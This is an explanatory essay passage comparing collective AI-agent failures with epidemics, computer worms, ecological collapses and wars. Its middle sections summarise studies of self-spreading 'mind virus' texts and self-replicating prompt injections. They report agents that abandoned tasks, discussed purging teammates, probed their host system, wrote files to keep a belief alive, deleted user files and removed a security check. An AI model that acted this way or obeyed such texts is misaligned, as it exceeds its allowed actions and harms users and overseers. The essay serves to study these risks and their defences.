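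In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marco Marani and colleagues used a much longer catalogue of several hundred epidemics since 1600 and estimated a tail index of 0.71. If we ignore the ceiling, the one-in-1,000 epidemic would be about 26 times the size of the one-in-100 epidemic, compared with 42 times for an index of 0.62.

Cirillo and Taleb count all the deaths in an epidemic, while Marani and colleagues divide the deaths by the world population and by the epidemic's duration. This difference matters a lot for the third plague pandemic, which lasted from 1855 to 1960. The 1918 influenza killed about three times as many people as that pandemic in total, according to Cirillo and Taleb's list, but about 110 times as many per year.

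The two lists also cover different periods. Cirillo and Taleb's includes the two epidemics that killed the largest shares of humanity, the Black Death and the sixth-century plague of Justinian, while Marani and colleagues' starts too late to include either. Only 12 of Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics began before 1500, although those centuries make up nearly four-fifths of the period they cover. Small epidemics in the ancient world seldom left a record, so a list that goes back that far probably contains too high a proportion of huge ones.

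Even so, the gap between 0.62 and 0.71 is small compared with the statistical error. Cirillo and Taleb's standard error is consistent with any index from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the one-in-1,000 epidemic could be anywhere from 4 to more than 400 times the size of the one-in-100 epidemic. The tail may not even follow a power law. Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”* and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted them about as well.

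The risk in any one year also depends on how often epidemics start, which neither index measures. Marani and colleagues found that this rate changed greatly over four centuries. Their estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 varied between 0.3 and 1.9 percent.

### A machine epidemic

Computers have had epidemics too. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), David Moore and colleagues counted at least 75,000 infected machines. The number doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the machines it could infect.

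At its initial pace, the worm could have spread from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but it slowed down because its copies filled the available network connections. No official could have organized a response that quickly, whereas early COVID-19 outbreaks took days to double.

Slammer did modest damage for a worm that infected nearly every computer it could. It didn't delete or steal anything, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Other worms have carried destructive payloads and done much more harm. NotPetya destroyed data on computers around the world in 2017, and a White House estimate put its cost at more than $10 billion.

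Slammer also shows that releasing a fix may not protect many people. Microsoft had released one for the flaw six months before the outbreak, but the owners of the infected machines had not installed it.

Computer worms are in several ways a closer precedent for AI agents than human diseases are. Both worms and agents operate at computer speed, many hosts may share one weakness, and an update can remove that weakness. The harm also depends on the payload and on what the host controls, whereas most of the harm in a pandemic is the death of the hosts themselves. The biology that made plague deadly has no causal link to the damage an agent might do, so a tail index for pandemic deaths doesn't carry over to agents, even if the equations for the spread do.

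Human disease is a better comparison than a computer worm in that exposure doesn't always cause infection and the pathogen can change as it spreads. Similarly, a text may fail to persuade an AI agent that reads it, and the agent may change the text when retelling it. A worm almost always infects a vulnerable machine it reaches, and its copies are normally identical.

### Texts that spread between agents

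Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic measured this kind of spread in *Mind Viruses* (August 2026). They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They used an automated search to develop texts that carry mind viruses, then tested them in two settings.

In the first, six coding agents worked on a shared software project. One of them began with a text that gave it a belief and an urge to spread that belief. It could only send messages, while the other five could write files, run commands and message one another. Each agent had 30 turns.

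Two of the beliefs were harmless, a love of whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were that one country should dominate the world, and that AI should dominate humans. The researchers tested the belief about one country with China, the United States and Germany.

Papadopoulos and colleagues judged which agents had caught the belief by what they chose to remember. The five agents that started without it each had a private memory file. Before the end, they received a warning that everything else would be erased and had one last turn to write down what mattered. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the belief. This is a strict measure, although an agent could still have written down the belief without acting on it later.

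The harmless beliefs spread across the models tested, except that DeepSeek V3.2 did not write the AI welfare belief into its memory, apparently because it lacked the skill. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents began designing software to translate whale calls. They also planned to contact whale researchers but had no email.

The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Where it spread, agents abandoned their tasks, and those on Gemini 3 Flash commonly discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined. They seldom went beyond discussion, though in one of 20 trials they sent a request to probe the system they were running on, and they more often wrote files intended to keep the belief alive.

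Much of the spread in this setting came directly from the first agent. When that agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to pass the belief to the others, far fewer agents adopted it. An epidemic in a large population also requires the new hosts to be contagious.

### A reproduction number for text

The second setting tested this. Two agents met, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Each newly infected agent then met new ones, and the researchers tracked the text from agent to agent, following the beliefs for up to ten steps.

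They also tested four texts that each told agents to take an action. The actions ranged from creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting files from a user's home directory. All four texts spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their infection rates stayed nearly constant after a small early drop. An attempt to spread instructions for stealing secrets failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

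How often an infected agent passed the text on depended heavily on where it had stored it. About 88 percent of infected agents had put it into a file that forms part of their standing instructions, and they passed it on in 55 percent of later encounters. The rest had stored it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17 percent, mostly because they never tried. The average across all infected agents is about 50 percent, so an agent that meets two susceptible agents infects about one, which gives an *R* of 1. With four such meetings *R* is 2, and by the final-size equation the text would reach 80 percent of a well-mixed population. With six meetings *R* is 3, and the text would reach 94 percent.

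Agents can meet far more often than that. An agent also stays infected until something removes the text from its files, so even a text that rarely infects an agent could spread. A 1 percent chance per encounter gives an *R* of 3 after 300 encounters.

The beliefs were less stable than the actions. Agents often retold them in their own words, and the message became more acceptable over several steps. A belief in American dominance, for example, turned into concern for the kind of computer system the agents were running on. The weakened message spread as well as before, so an infection can remain contagious after losing most of its intended harm. Texts that agents copied word for word changed much less.

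### Why harmful texts spread less

Harmful texts spread less easily because many models refuse them. No harmful belief spread in the second setting when the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that spreading a harmful text requires overcoming a model's safety training, so developers who strengthen that training also reduce the spread. Human epidemics lack this protection, since a virus's deadliness does not make a person's body harder to infect.

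An agent will stop harm from spreading only if it recognizes the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected AI supremacy, but agents running on it deleted files when the text described the deletion as routine tidying.

Resistance also varied in ways that general ability did not explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even the agent meant to start the infection removed the text from its own instructions and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 had been immune to AI supremacy in the first setting, but it was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5.

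Agents with no task or defined personality were the easiest to infect. Those with a task often caught the text but then got distracted and forgot to pass it on. Presenting the conversation as taking place over a social network also reduced infections, because it made the agents more suspicious.

By far the most effective protection was a paragraph in an agent's standing instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. It gave near-total immunity, even when the researchers searched automatically for texts that could get past it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the text, so immunity spread through messages, as the infection had. Few human vaccines spread from person to person, although the live oral polio vaccine sometimes does.

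The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the text had to compete with unrelated posts. Their usual methods failed there. The text spread moderately on Gemini 3 Flash, but only when they combined it with an ordinary computer virus. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such texts but no evidence of great success.

The researchers conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. The second setting made infection fairly easy because it connected idle agents in pairs and let them edit their own standing instructions. But the researchers did little to optimize their search and gave agents only a short time to act, so a determined attacker might do better.

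### Instructions that reproduce themselves

A mind virus works by persuasion in open conversation. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads while working, such as an email. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found injections that also made agents copy them into the emails, files and workplace messages they produced (Cross 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In one test an agent also deleted a folder of reports, and in another an agent removed a security check from a program.

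All of this happened in simulation, and OpenAI saw no effects outside it. Cross notes that the published examples show a single agent reproducing the instructions. An epidemic could begin only if a second agent read, obeyed and copied them, so the examples don't provide a reproduction number. They do show that an agent can spread harmful instructions while doing an ordinary task for its user, without adopting any belief.

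OpenAI is training its models to resist these injections, and earlier training of this kind worked quickly. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), one type of attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. If a self-copying text succeeded at that rate in each encounter, an infected agent would infect an average of one in every 2,000 agents it met. OpenAI did not test self-copying, so the actual rate could be higher.

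### Faster spread and faster immunity

The comparison between epidemics and AI agents is direct when agents read and copy one another's text. The text corresponds to the pathogen, messages and shared files correspond to physical contact, and each new copy can be as strong as the last. Agents that only trade on prices or share a server can still fail together, but they don't infect one another in this sense.

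Where the comparison with epidemics holds, harm can both spread and be stopped much faster among agents than among people. If the company with 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use had the same share of agents, and could make its model immune with a single update, that update would stop the spread of any text with an *R* below about 5. Before the update, though, that 80.5 percent could all be susceptible to the same text because they run the same model. Agents on models that people run on their own machines would stay vulnerable until their owners changed something.

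A general warning can therefore protect agents from a text that nobody has seen yet, but only if their owners add it beforehand. Owners may not act in time, as with the machines that Slammer infected, whose owners had six months to install a fix. A text could reach most of a connected population before anyone noticed it. Cleaning up would then be difficult, because any agent still infected could reinfect those that had not become immune.

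The damage would depend on what the infected agents could do. An agent that can only summarize documents might mislead its user or waste their time, while one with access to a company's files could destroy those files. Owners can reduce this harm by limiting what each agent may do without approval, even if the text remains just as contagious. A disease can't kill more people than it infects, but a single infected agent that controls a hospital's equipment or a city's water supply could injure thousands of people who have never used an AI agent.

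## Ecological collapses: slow pressure and abrupt change

Farmers who share a pasture can ruin it by each adding a few animals. The grass thins slightly every year, and then one year most of it disappears. Ecologists call this a regime shift, an abrupt and hard-to-reverse change from one stable state to another. The farmers can cause it without passing a debt, an overload or an infection to one another.

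### A pasture with two stable states

In 1975 the ecologist Imanuel Noy-Meir published a model of how grazing can do this, and May, who later compared banks with ecosystems, developed it in 1977. Let *x* be the amount of grass, measured so that animals get half their fill when *x* is 1, and let *h* be the most that the whole herd can eat. For a pasture that can hold 10 units of grass, a simple version of the model is

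*dx*/*dt* = *x*(1 − *x*/10) − *h* *x*²/(1 + *x*²).

Growth, *x*(1 − *x*/10), is fastest when the pasture is half full. Grazing, *h* *x*²/(1 + *x*²), levels off because animals stop eating once they are full.

Suppose the farmers enlarge the herd slowly. The grass declines smoothly until *h* reaches 2.60 and *x* is 4.8, just under half the maximum. The animals still get 96 percent of what they could eat, so the farmers see little sign of trouble. If they add any more animals, the herd eats more than grows back. Thinner grass grows more slowly while the animals eat almost as much as before, so the pasture collapses to 4 percent of its maximum.

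Removing the last few animals added doesn't bring the grass back, because so little is left that even a smaller herd can eat all the new growth. The farmers have to reduce *h* to 1.79, which is 31 percent below the level that caused the collapse. The grass then recovers to 77 percent of its maximum. Between those two values of *h*, the same herd can live on a green pasture or a bare one, depending on what happened earlier, an effect called hysteresis.

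*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes shallow lakes that can be either clear and full of plants or murky with algae, and land that can support either closed forest or open savanna. A system with two possible states like these may look healthy until shortly before it collapses, so a record of small losses is weak evidence that the next loss will be small.

### When many species interact

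A large community can also be unstable because of its complexity. Haldane and May began from May's 1972 result on this, which ecologists usually write as a condition for stability,

*s*√(*SC*) < 1,

where *S* is the number of species, *C* the share of pairs that interact and *s* the typical strength of an interaction. Strength is relative to how quickly a species would recover from a disturbance on its own. The average species feels the effects of *SC* others. Random effects partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. Once it exceeds the species' own tendency to recover, small disturbances grow. With 100 species and a *C* of 0.1, each species feels about ten others, and *s* has to be below 0.32. With 1,000 species, the limit is 0.1.

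Real interactions are not random, and Allesina and Tang (2012) calculated how this affects stability in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*. When prey become more common, predators multiply and eat more of them, which counteracts the change. Mutualistic species, which help each other, amplify changes instead. If interaction strengths follow a bell curve, the limit for the same 100 species rises from 0.32 to 0.87 when every pair is predator and prey, and falls to 0.13 when every pair is mutualistic. Allesina and Tang also found that predator–prey networks were less likely to be stable when they had a realistic food-web structure or a large share of weak interactions.

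We could therefore learn little about the stability of a group of AI agents from the number of links among them unless we also knew how the agents respond to one another. Agents that copy each other's choices are closer to mutualists than to predators and prey. The condition also predicts only whether a small disturbance will grow, not how much will be lost before the growth stops.

### Cod and corn

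On July 2, 1992, Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland. Catches had peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by the early 1990s about 1 percent of the earlier adult stock was left. The collapse put about 35,000 fishers and fish-plant workers out of work and cost more than $200 million a year in landings, according to *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems* (Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues, 2026). Canada did not formally end the moratorium until 2024, when it set a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

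Canada had controlled most of the fishing grounds since 1977 and set quotas based on scientific advice, so fishing was not unrestricted in the fishery's last years. People still often cite the collapse as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more but everyone loses when all do. As their numbers fell, the cod gathered in dense shoals that trawlers could still catch easily, so scientists who relied partly on catch rates overestimated the stock. The slow recovery is consistent with hysteresis, although cold water and a shortage of the small fish that cod eat may also have contributed.

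The American corn crop failed in 1970 for a different reason. To produce hybrid seed, companies need plants that don't pollinate themselves, so workers used to remove the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. Breeders then found corn with a trait, known as Texas cytoplasm, that kept it from producing fertile pollen. By 1970 about 85 percent of American hybrid corn carried this trait. Farmers could choose among many hybrids from competing companies, but nearly all of them had Texas cytoplasm, which also made them highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight.

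The blight destroyed about 15 percent of the national crop, worth around a billion dollars, and some southern fields lost nearly everything. Researchers in the Philippines had reported the weakness in 1961. Seed companies went back to ordinary corn and removed the tassels by hand again, and the 1971 harvest was a record.

The fungus spread as an epidemic does, but the size of the loss depended on genetic uniformity. Counting brands would have overstated the diversity of the corn crop, and it could do the same for AI agents that share a model. The corn case is moderately reassuring, because growers had a safe alternative and could replace the whole crop within a couple of seasons. Owners of AI agents could switch models much faster, as long as the alternative doesn't have the same fault.

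### Are thresholds common in nature?

*Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* recounts that regime shifts have long been easier to demonstrate in models than in the field. In 2020, ecologists tested how common thresholds are by combining 36 meta-analyses with 4,601 measured effects of warming, fertilizer, fishing and other pressures. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. If there were a threshold, the responses should also spread out where some ecosystems have crossed it and others have not, and they should form separate clusters. The spread changed significantly in eight of the meta-analyses, but in a way consistent with a threshold in only three, and none contained separate clusters.

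These results do not show that thresholds are rare. In the ecologists' own simulations, moderate noise was enough to hide real thresholds. Four other researchers replied in 2021 that pooling data from many ecosystems with different thresholds would also hide them, and that there was good evidence of thresholds in many individual cases. They also argued that people are more cautious when they know a threshold might exist, as fishers were in experiments.

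The original group answered that researchers who look for a threshold and find none rarely publish the result, so nobody knows what share of ecosystems the confirmed cases represent. They also warned that limits tend to become targets. Officials given a range of safe catches, for example, often set the quota near the top.

The two groups agree that thresholds exist and are hard to locate, and Hemraj and Carstensen (2025), in *Towards ecosystem‐based techniques for tipping point detection*, still call detection a challenge. This uncertainty weakens the argument from precedent whichever group is right about how common thresholds are. Small early harms are a fair guide to larger ones if damage usually grows gradually, but a poor guide if a threshold lies ahead, and past data may not show which is the case.

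### From lost jobs to lost species

Ecological collapses have happened on two very different scales. Local collapses, such as those of cod and corn, lead to lost jobs and money but may kill nobody. In the worst mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, between 81 and 96 percent of marine species died out. In another, 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds.

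Five major mass extinctions have occurred in about 540 million years, roughly one per 100 million years. If they occurred at random at that rate, the chance of one in any century would be about one in a million. That rate is a poor guide to extinctions that people cause. Volcanic eruptions and an asteroid set off the best-understood of the five, so those extinctions are also weak examples of harm that arises from interaction, even though losses then spread through food webs.

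The two scales don't form one series because they measure different things. Fisheries have records of income, crops have records of yield, and the fossil record is of species that died out long before there were people to harm. Even among recent collapses, the harm to people has little to do with the size of the ecological loss. Nearly all the northern cod disappeared, but Newfoundlanders had unemployment payments and other food. The potato blight that reached Ireland in 1845 damaged a single crop, and about a million people died because the poor had little else to eat and the government's relief was inadequate.

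A tail index for ecological collapses would therefore depend heavily on the chosen unit and on which events count. The largest possible loss is everything people need from other species, so there is no useful upper limit short of human extinction. Estimating the harm from a collapse among AI agents would require knowing how much people depended on what was lost and how soon they could replace it.

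### Language models in charge of a fishery

Several experiments have given AI agents a shared resource and observed whether they use it up. The best known is GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced to test language models. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the group can safely take 50 tons a month. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out.

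Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake, a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs, while many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. When a selfish newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 percent.

Newer experiments show that survival depends at least as much on the rules as on the model. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents draw on a shared pool for 12 rounds. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models with detailed results preserved the pool in every run. Survival rates fell by an average of 77 percent in a version where one agent acted last and could take everything the others had left. GPT-5 agents went from surviving every run to surviving none.

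The high survival among equals partly reflects the payoffs. Each agent received a quarter of whatever stayed in the pool, so withdrawing 3 units earned it 1 but reduced its share of the remainder by 0.75. Agents had little incentive to overuse the pool, which makes these survival rates a poor comparison with GovSim's.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents on the GovSim lake could write laws as short programs and vote on them. Eight models each played five runs per condition, and every agent needed seven units of fish per round. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved. With plenty of fish, the success rate rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75 percent with them, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no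 longer feed all five agents, the success rate was zero without laws and 2.5 percent with them.

The agents proposed solutions, including laws to exile a member so that the rest could survive, but usually voted them down. A common treasury of 100 units helped more, raising the success rate to 27.5 percent. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents survived. The contrast between Newfoundland and Ireland suggests that human responses to scarcity also depend on reserves.

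An experiment with an energy reserve comes closer to having a real threshold. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked four copies of a model to keep their own electricity supply running for 24 rounds. The agents could not communicate. Their shared reserve renewed itself fastest when half full and not at all when empty, as grass does. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round more than they could supply themselves.

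The reserve lasted when its peak renewal was 11 or more. When the peak was 9.2, the reserve ran almost empty in 29 of 30 runs, usually after many rounds of slight overuse. The agents could have prevented this by cutting some demand or sharing more of their daytime surplus. A calculation showed that even selfish users would preserve the reserve if they cared enough about later rounds. More reasoning helped Gemini-3.1-flash-lite considerably but not the other two models.

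These groups are all tiny compared with a real AI agent ecosystem. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups by having models write their strategies as programs in advance, some selfish and some public-spirited. Simulated users then copied whichever setups earned the most. In the common-resource game, groups of four reached 91 percent of the best possible welfare, while groups of 64 reached 15 percent. One agent's restraint makes less difference in a larger group, so selfish strategies spread more easily. However, the programs could not negotiate, and discussion improved the results in GovSim. Elections may help too, since groups with an elected policy had the best survival and welfare in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026).

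### A population that stays tipped

Most of these games have a point of collapse because the designers put one there. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found alternative stable states that arose from the models' own behaviour. Each of 50 agents supported one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what the others supported and asked it to choose again. Its chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

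*P* = ½{1 + tanh[β(*m* + *b*)]},

where *m* is the first opinion's lead, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity and *b* is the model's own bias. A group can stay stuck on the opinion its members would otherwise reject if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β). When β is 2, that limit is 0.27, so a bias equivalent to a lead of 27 percentage points is just too strong for the group to get stuck.

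For one pair of opposing views about gender, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds. The original 50 agents switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the 35, even though none of the 50 remembered the earlier rounds. This is hysteresis, as on the bare pasture. For renewable energy against fossil fuels, the group returned to its original view even after the researchers had added and removed 225 stubborn agents. With Gemma 3 27B, a majority could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 percent with ChatGPT.

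The agents had no task, no evidence to consult and nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so the experiment shows the mechanism but not the harm. It also suggests that removing the cause of a failure might not end it, and owners might have to reset the agents or push them back to their earlier behavior.

### What agents could use up

Agents could overuse many shared resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the examples of a shared account for computing services and the water in a reservoir, and warns that agents that hold back will lose out to those that don't. Unlike cod, computing capacity usually returns as soon as demand falls. The clogged queue at AWS in 2025 was an exception. Engineers had to limit new work to clear it, just as the farmers had to shrink their herd.

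Regime shifts are more plausible for resources whose renewal depends on how much of them is left. People answer questions on a forum partly because others do, and they read messages from strangers because most are worth reading. If agents flood these channels with text, some contributors may leave, which gives the others less reason to stay. Trust, shared data and human attention could all decline in this way, and reducing the number of messages later might not bring people back.

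There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Willis and colleagues mention that programs collecting training data accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites, but that was overload rather than a lasting change of state. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after people sent too many worthless ones written with AI. That is a better example of used-up attention, though the senders were people and the developers could stop the payments before the damage got worse.

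Fisheries and pastures have often lasted for generations where the users monitor one another, enforce quotas and punish repeat offenders more severely. A company that controls access to a shared computer system can do all of this automatically. Nobody has similar control over public trust or the open web. As with the cod quotas, a limit also protects a resource only if someone can measure how much is left.

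## Wars: escalation between parties that anticipate each other

Armies mean to hurt their opponents, and each side decides how far to go partly by guessing what the other will do. Fishers who exhaust a stock seldom mean to ruin one another, and depositors, who also guess at one another's plans before a bank run, only want their own money back.

Some wars may count as emergent collective failures, which nobody would predict from any one party alone, even though the harm in war is deliberate. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed how two rational states can end up in a war that leaves both worse off than an agreement they could have made beforehand. The case is weaker when a ruler invades to take a neighbour's land, because anyone who knew the ruler's plans could have foreseen the harm.

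### The bargain that both sides miss

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 100. A would win a war with a probability of 60 percent, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*_A and *c*_B, as fractions of what is at stake, both sides prefer any split that gives A a share between

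*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B.

This range is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon therefore rejects the common explanation that states fight because they expect to gain more than they lose. Such a state would still do better to get the same gain without fighting. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting is not a sufficient explanation either, because it doesn't explain why they fail to reach a deal.

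One reason is private information. If A believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects 70 from a war. If B puts its own chance at 60 percent, it expects 50. Together they want 120 from a territory worth 100, so no split can satisfy both. They could correct the error by comparing their forces honestly, but a weak state gets a better deal if its rival thinks it is strong. Each side therefore has reason to exaggerate its strength and to doubt the other's claims.

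States can also fail to reach a bargain because they cannot make binding promises. Suppose B is in decline, and its chance of winning a war will soon fall from 40 percent to 10 percent. After costs, a war is worth 30 to B now but nothing once it has declined, so A could then demand almost everything. Both would gain if A could bind itself to leave B with 35 for good, but no court can hold A to that promise, so B may attack while it still has a fair chance. Fearon considers a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing because states can usually compensate each other in other ways.

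When private information or an inability to commit to an agreement causes a war, the harm comes from the relation between the parties, so the war is a fair example of emergent failure. Fearon sets aside wars caused by irrational leaders, and wars caused by leaders who enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks the second kind is very important in practice. Such wars may need only one willing party. Historians still disagree about whether the First World War was a war that nobody wanted or one that Germany sought.

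Even full knowledge of both sides might not be enough to predict a war. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### An arms race in two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described a simpler route to conflict. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two evenly matched countries, his equations are

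*dx*/*dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*,

*dy*/*dt* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*.

Each country adds arms in proportion *k* to its rival's and sheds them in proportion *a* to its own, because arms are a burden. Each also adds arms at a constant rate *g*, because of grievances that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival. The race stops when each side's arms equal *g*/(*a* − *k*). If *a* is 1, that level is 10*g* when *k* is 0.9 and 100*g* when *k* is 0.99. When *k* reaches *a*, the arms grow without limit. The arithmetic is the same as for forced selling and for cascades on a grid.

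An arms race that will level off can look very much like one that won't. Suppose both countries start with no arms and *a* is 1 per year. After ten years, each has 9.5*g* if *k* is 0.99 and 10.5*g* if *k* is 1.01. Each country's arms eventually level off at 100*g* in the first case and grow without limit in the second, but an observer with a decade of slightly inaccurate data could not tell the two races apart.

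Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. If *n* equal countries each react to the total arms of the others, each country's equilibrium level of arms is *g*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*). If *a* is 1 and *k* is 0.6, two countries settle at 2.5*g* but three never settle. With the same *a*, a hundred countries would be stable only if *k* were below about 0.01. Testing AI agents in pairs could therefore miss an arms race that begins only when larger groups interact.

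The evidence that real countries follow these equations is weak. Richardson took the rapid growth in military spending by Europe's two alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support, but he also noted that other wars had begun without an arms race. Smith adds that a country's own arms industry can make spending grow in the same way, without any reaction to a rival. India and Pakistan fitted the equations better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. A runaway arms race may also end in bankruptcy instead of war.

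Richardson called his arms race equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That makes them a better model of programs with fixed rules for responding to threats than of governments. Thinking ahead can slow an arms race if both sides see where it leads, but it can also start a war earlier if one side decides to strike first.

### How deadly wars have been

Richardson also found that the number of deaths per war between 1820 and 1945 followed a power law, and that wars broke out at random times but at a constant average rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found the data consistent with them.

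The power law holds for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its density exponent is 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07, so the tail index is about 0.53. This makes the one-in-1,000 war about 77 times as deadly as the one-in-100 war, though statistical error alone allows any ratio from about 30 to 370. Taken literally, the curve implies that about one in 1,600 of these wars would kill more soldiers than there are people on Earth. The curve must drop more steeply before that point, which is why Cirillo and Taleb built a ceiling into their own estimate.

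Counts of battle deaths leave out most civilians. Clauset's data include 16.6 million battle deaths for the Second World War, while Cirillo and Taleb list 73 million deaths of all kinds. Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance per century of another war with at least 16.6 million battle deaths if the pattern of the past two centuries continues.

The largest wars are so much deadlier than the rest because fighting can intensify after it has begun. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares each year's deaths with the previous year's for wars between 1946 and 2008. Longer wars were only slightly deadlier overall. The yearly changes in deaths were extremely uneven, and a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Simulated wars without such changes never became as large as the real ones.

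If a war's yearly deaths are equally likely to rise or fall tenfold, they increase on average. After a year with 10,000 deaths, the next would have either 100,000 or 1,000, for an average of 50,500. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, which limited their size. Wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation, although the yearly data include only 22 of them.

### Has war declined?

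No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War in scale, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined. If he is right about war, the older record makes the present danger look greater than it is.

The relative quiet after 1940 may be chance, because heavy-tailed processes can produce long quiet periods even when the underlying risk is constant. Clauset counted wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths as large. One began every 6.2 years on average before 1940, but only every 12.8 years from then until 2003. He simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62 percent of them contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. The quiet would have to last about another hundred years to be good evidence that the risk had changed. Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar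 conclusion. In their data, wars that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are weak evidence of a trend.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker writes that the long peace is a fact about the past and not a forecast. He thinks luck is an unlikely explanation, because conscription and territorial conquest have also declined and rich countries no longer plan wars against one another. These are changes in the causes of war, and they would be slow to show up in a count of deaths. He agrees that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from a catastrophic war, and he accepts that wars may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become worse.

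The political scientist Bear Braumoeller answered Pinker in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but saw no long-term decline in how often wars occur or how deadly they are. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated a 13 percent chance that some war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle, assuming 50 wars per century. He also gave any war that passes 1,000 battle deaths about a 1 percent chance of becoming more intense than every international war of the past two centuries. The record rule gives almost the same chance, 1 in 96, for the next war after 95.

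Braumoeller also objected to measuring deaths per head, since that figure falls whenever population grows faster than the number of deaths. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports his estimate that wars involving the whole international system have broken out about twice a century. With a 2 percent chance of such a war each year, there is a 24 percent chance of having none for 70 years by luck alone. That chance falls to 5 percent only after 150 years.

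Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepted Braumoeller's main finding but noted that, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, there had been no war between states since 2003. That was the longest such gap since before Napoleon. The gap ended by 2022 at the latest, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

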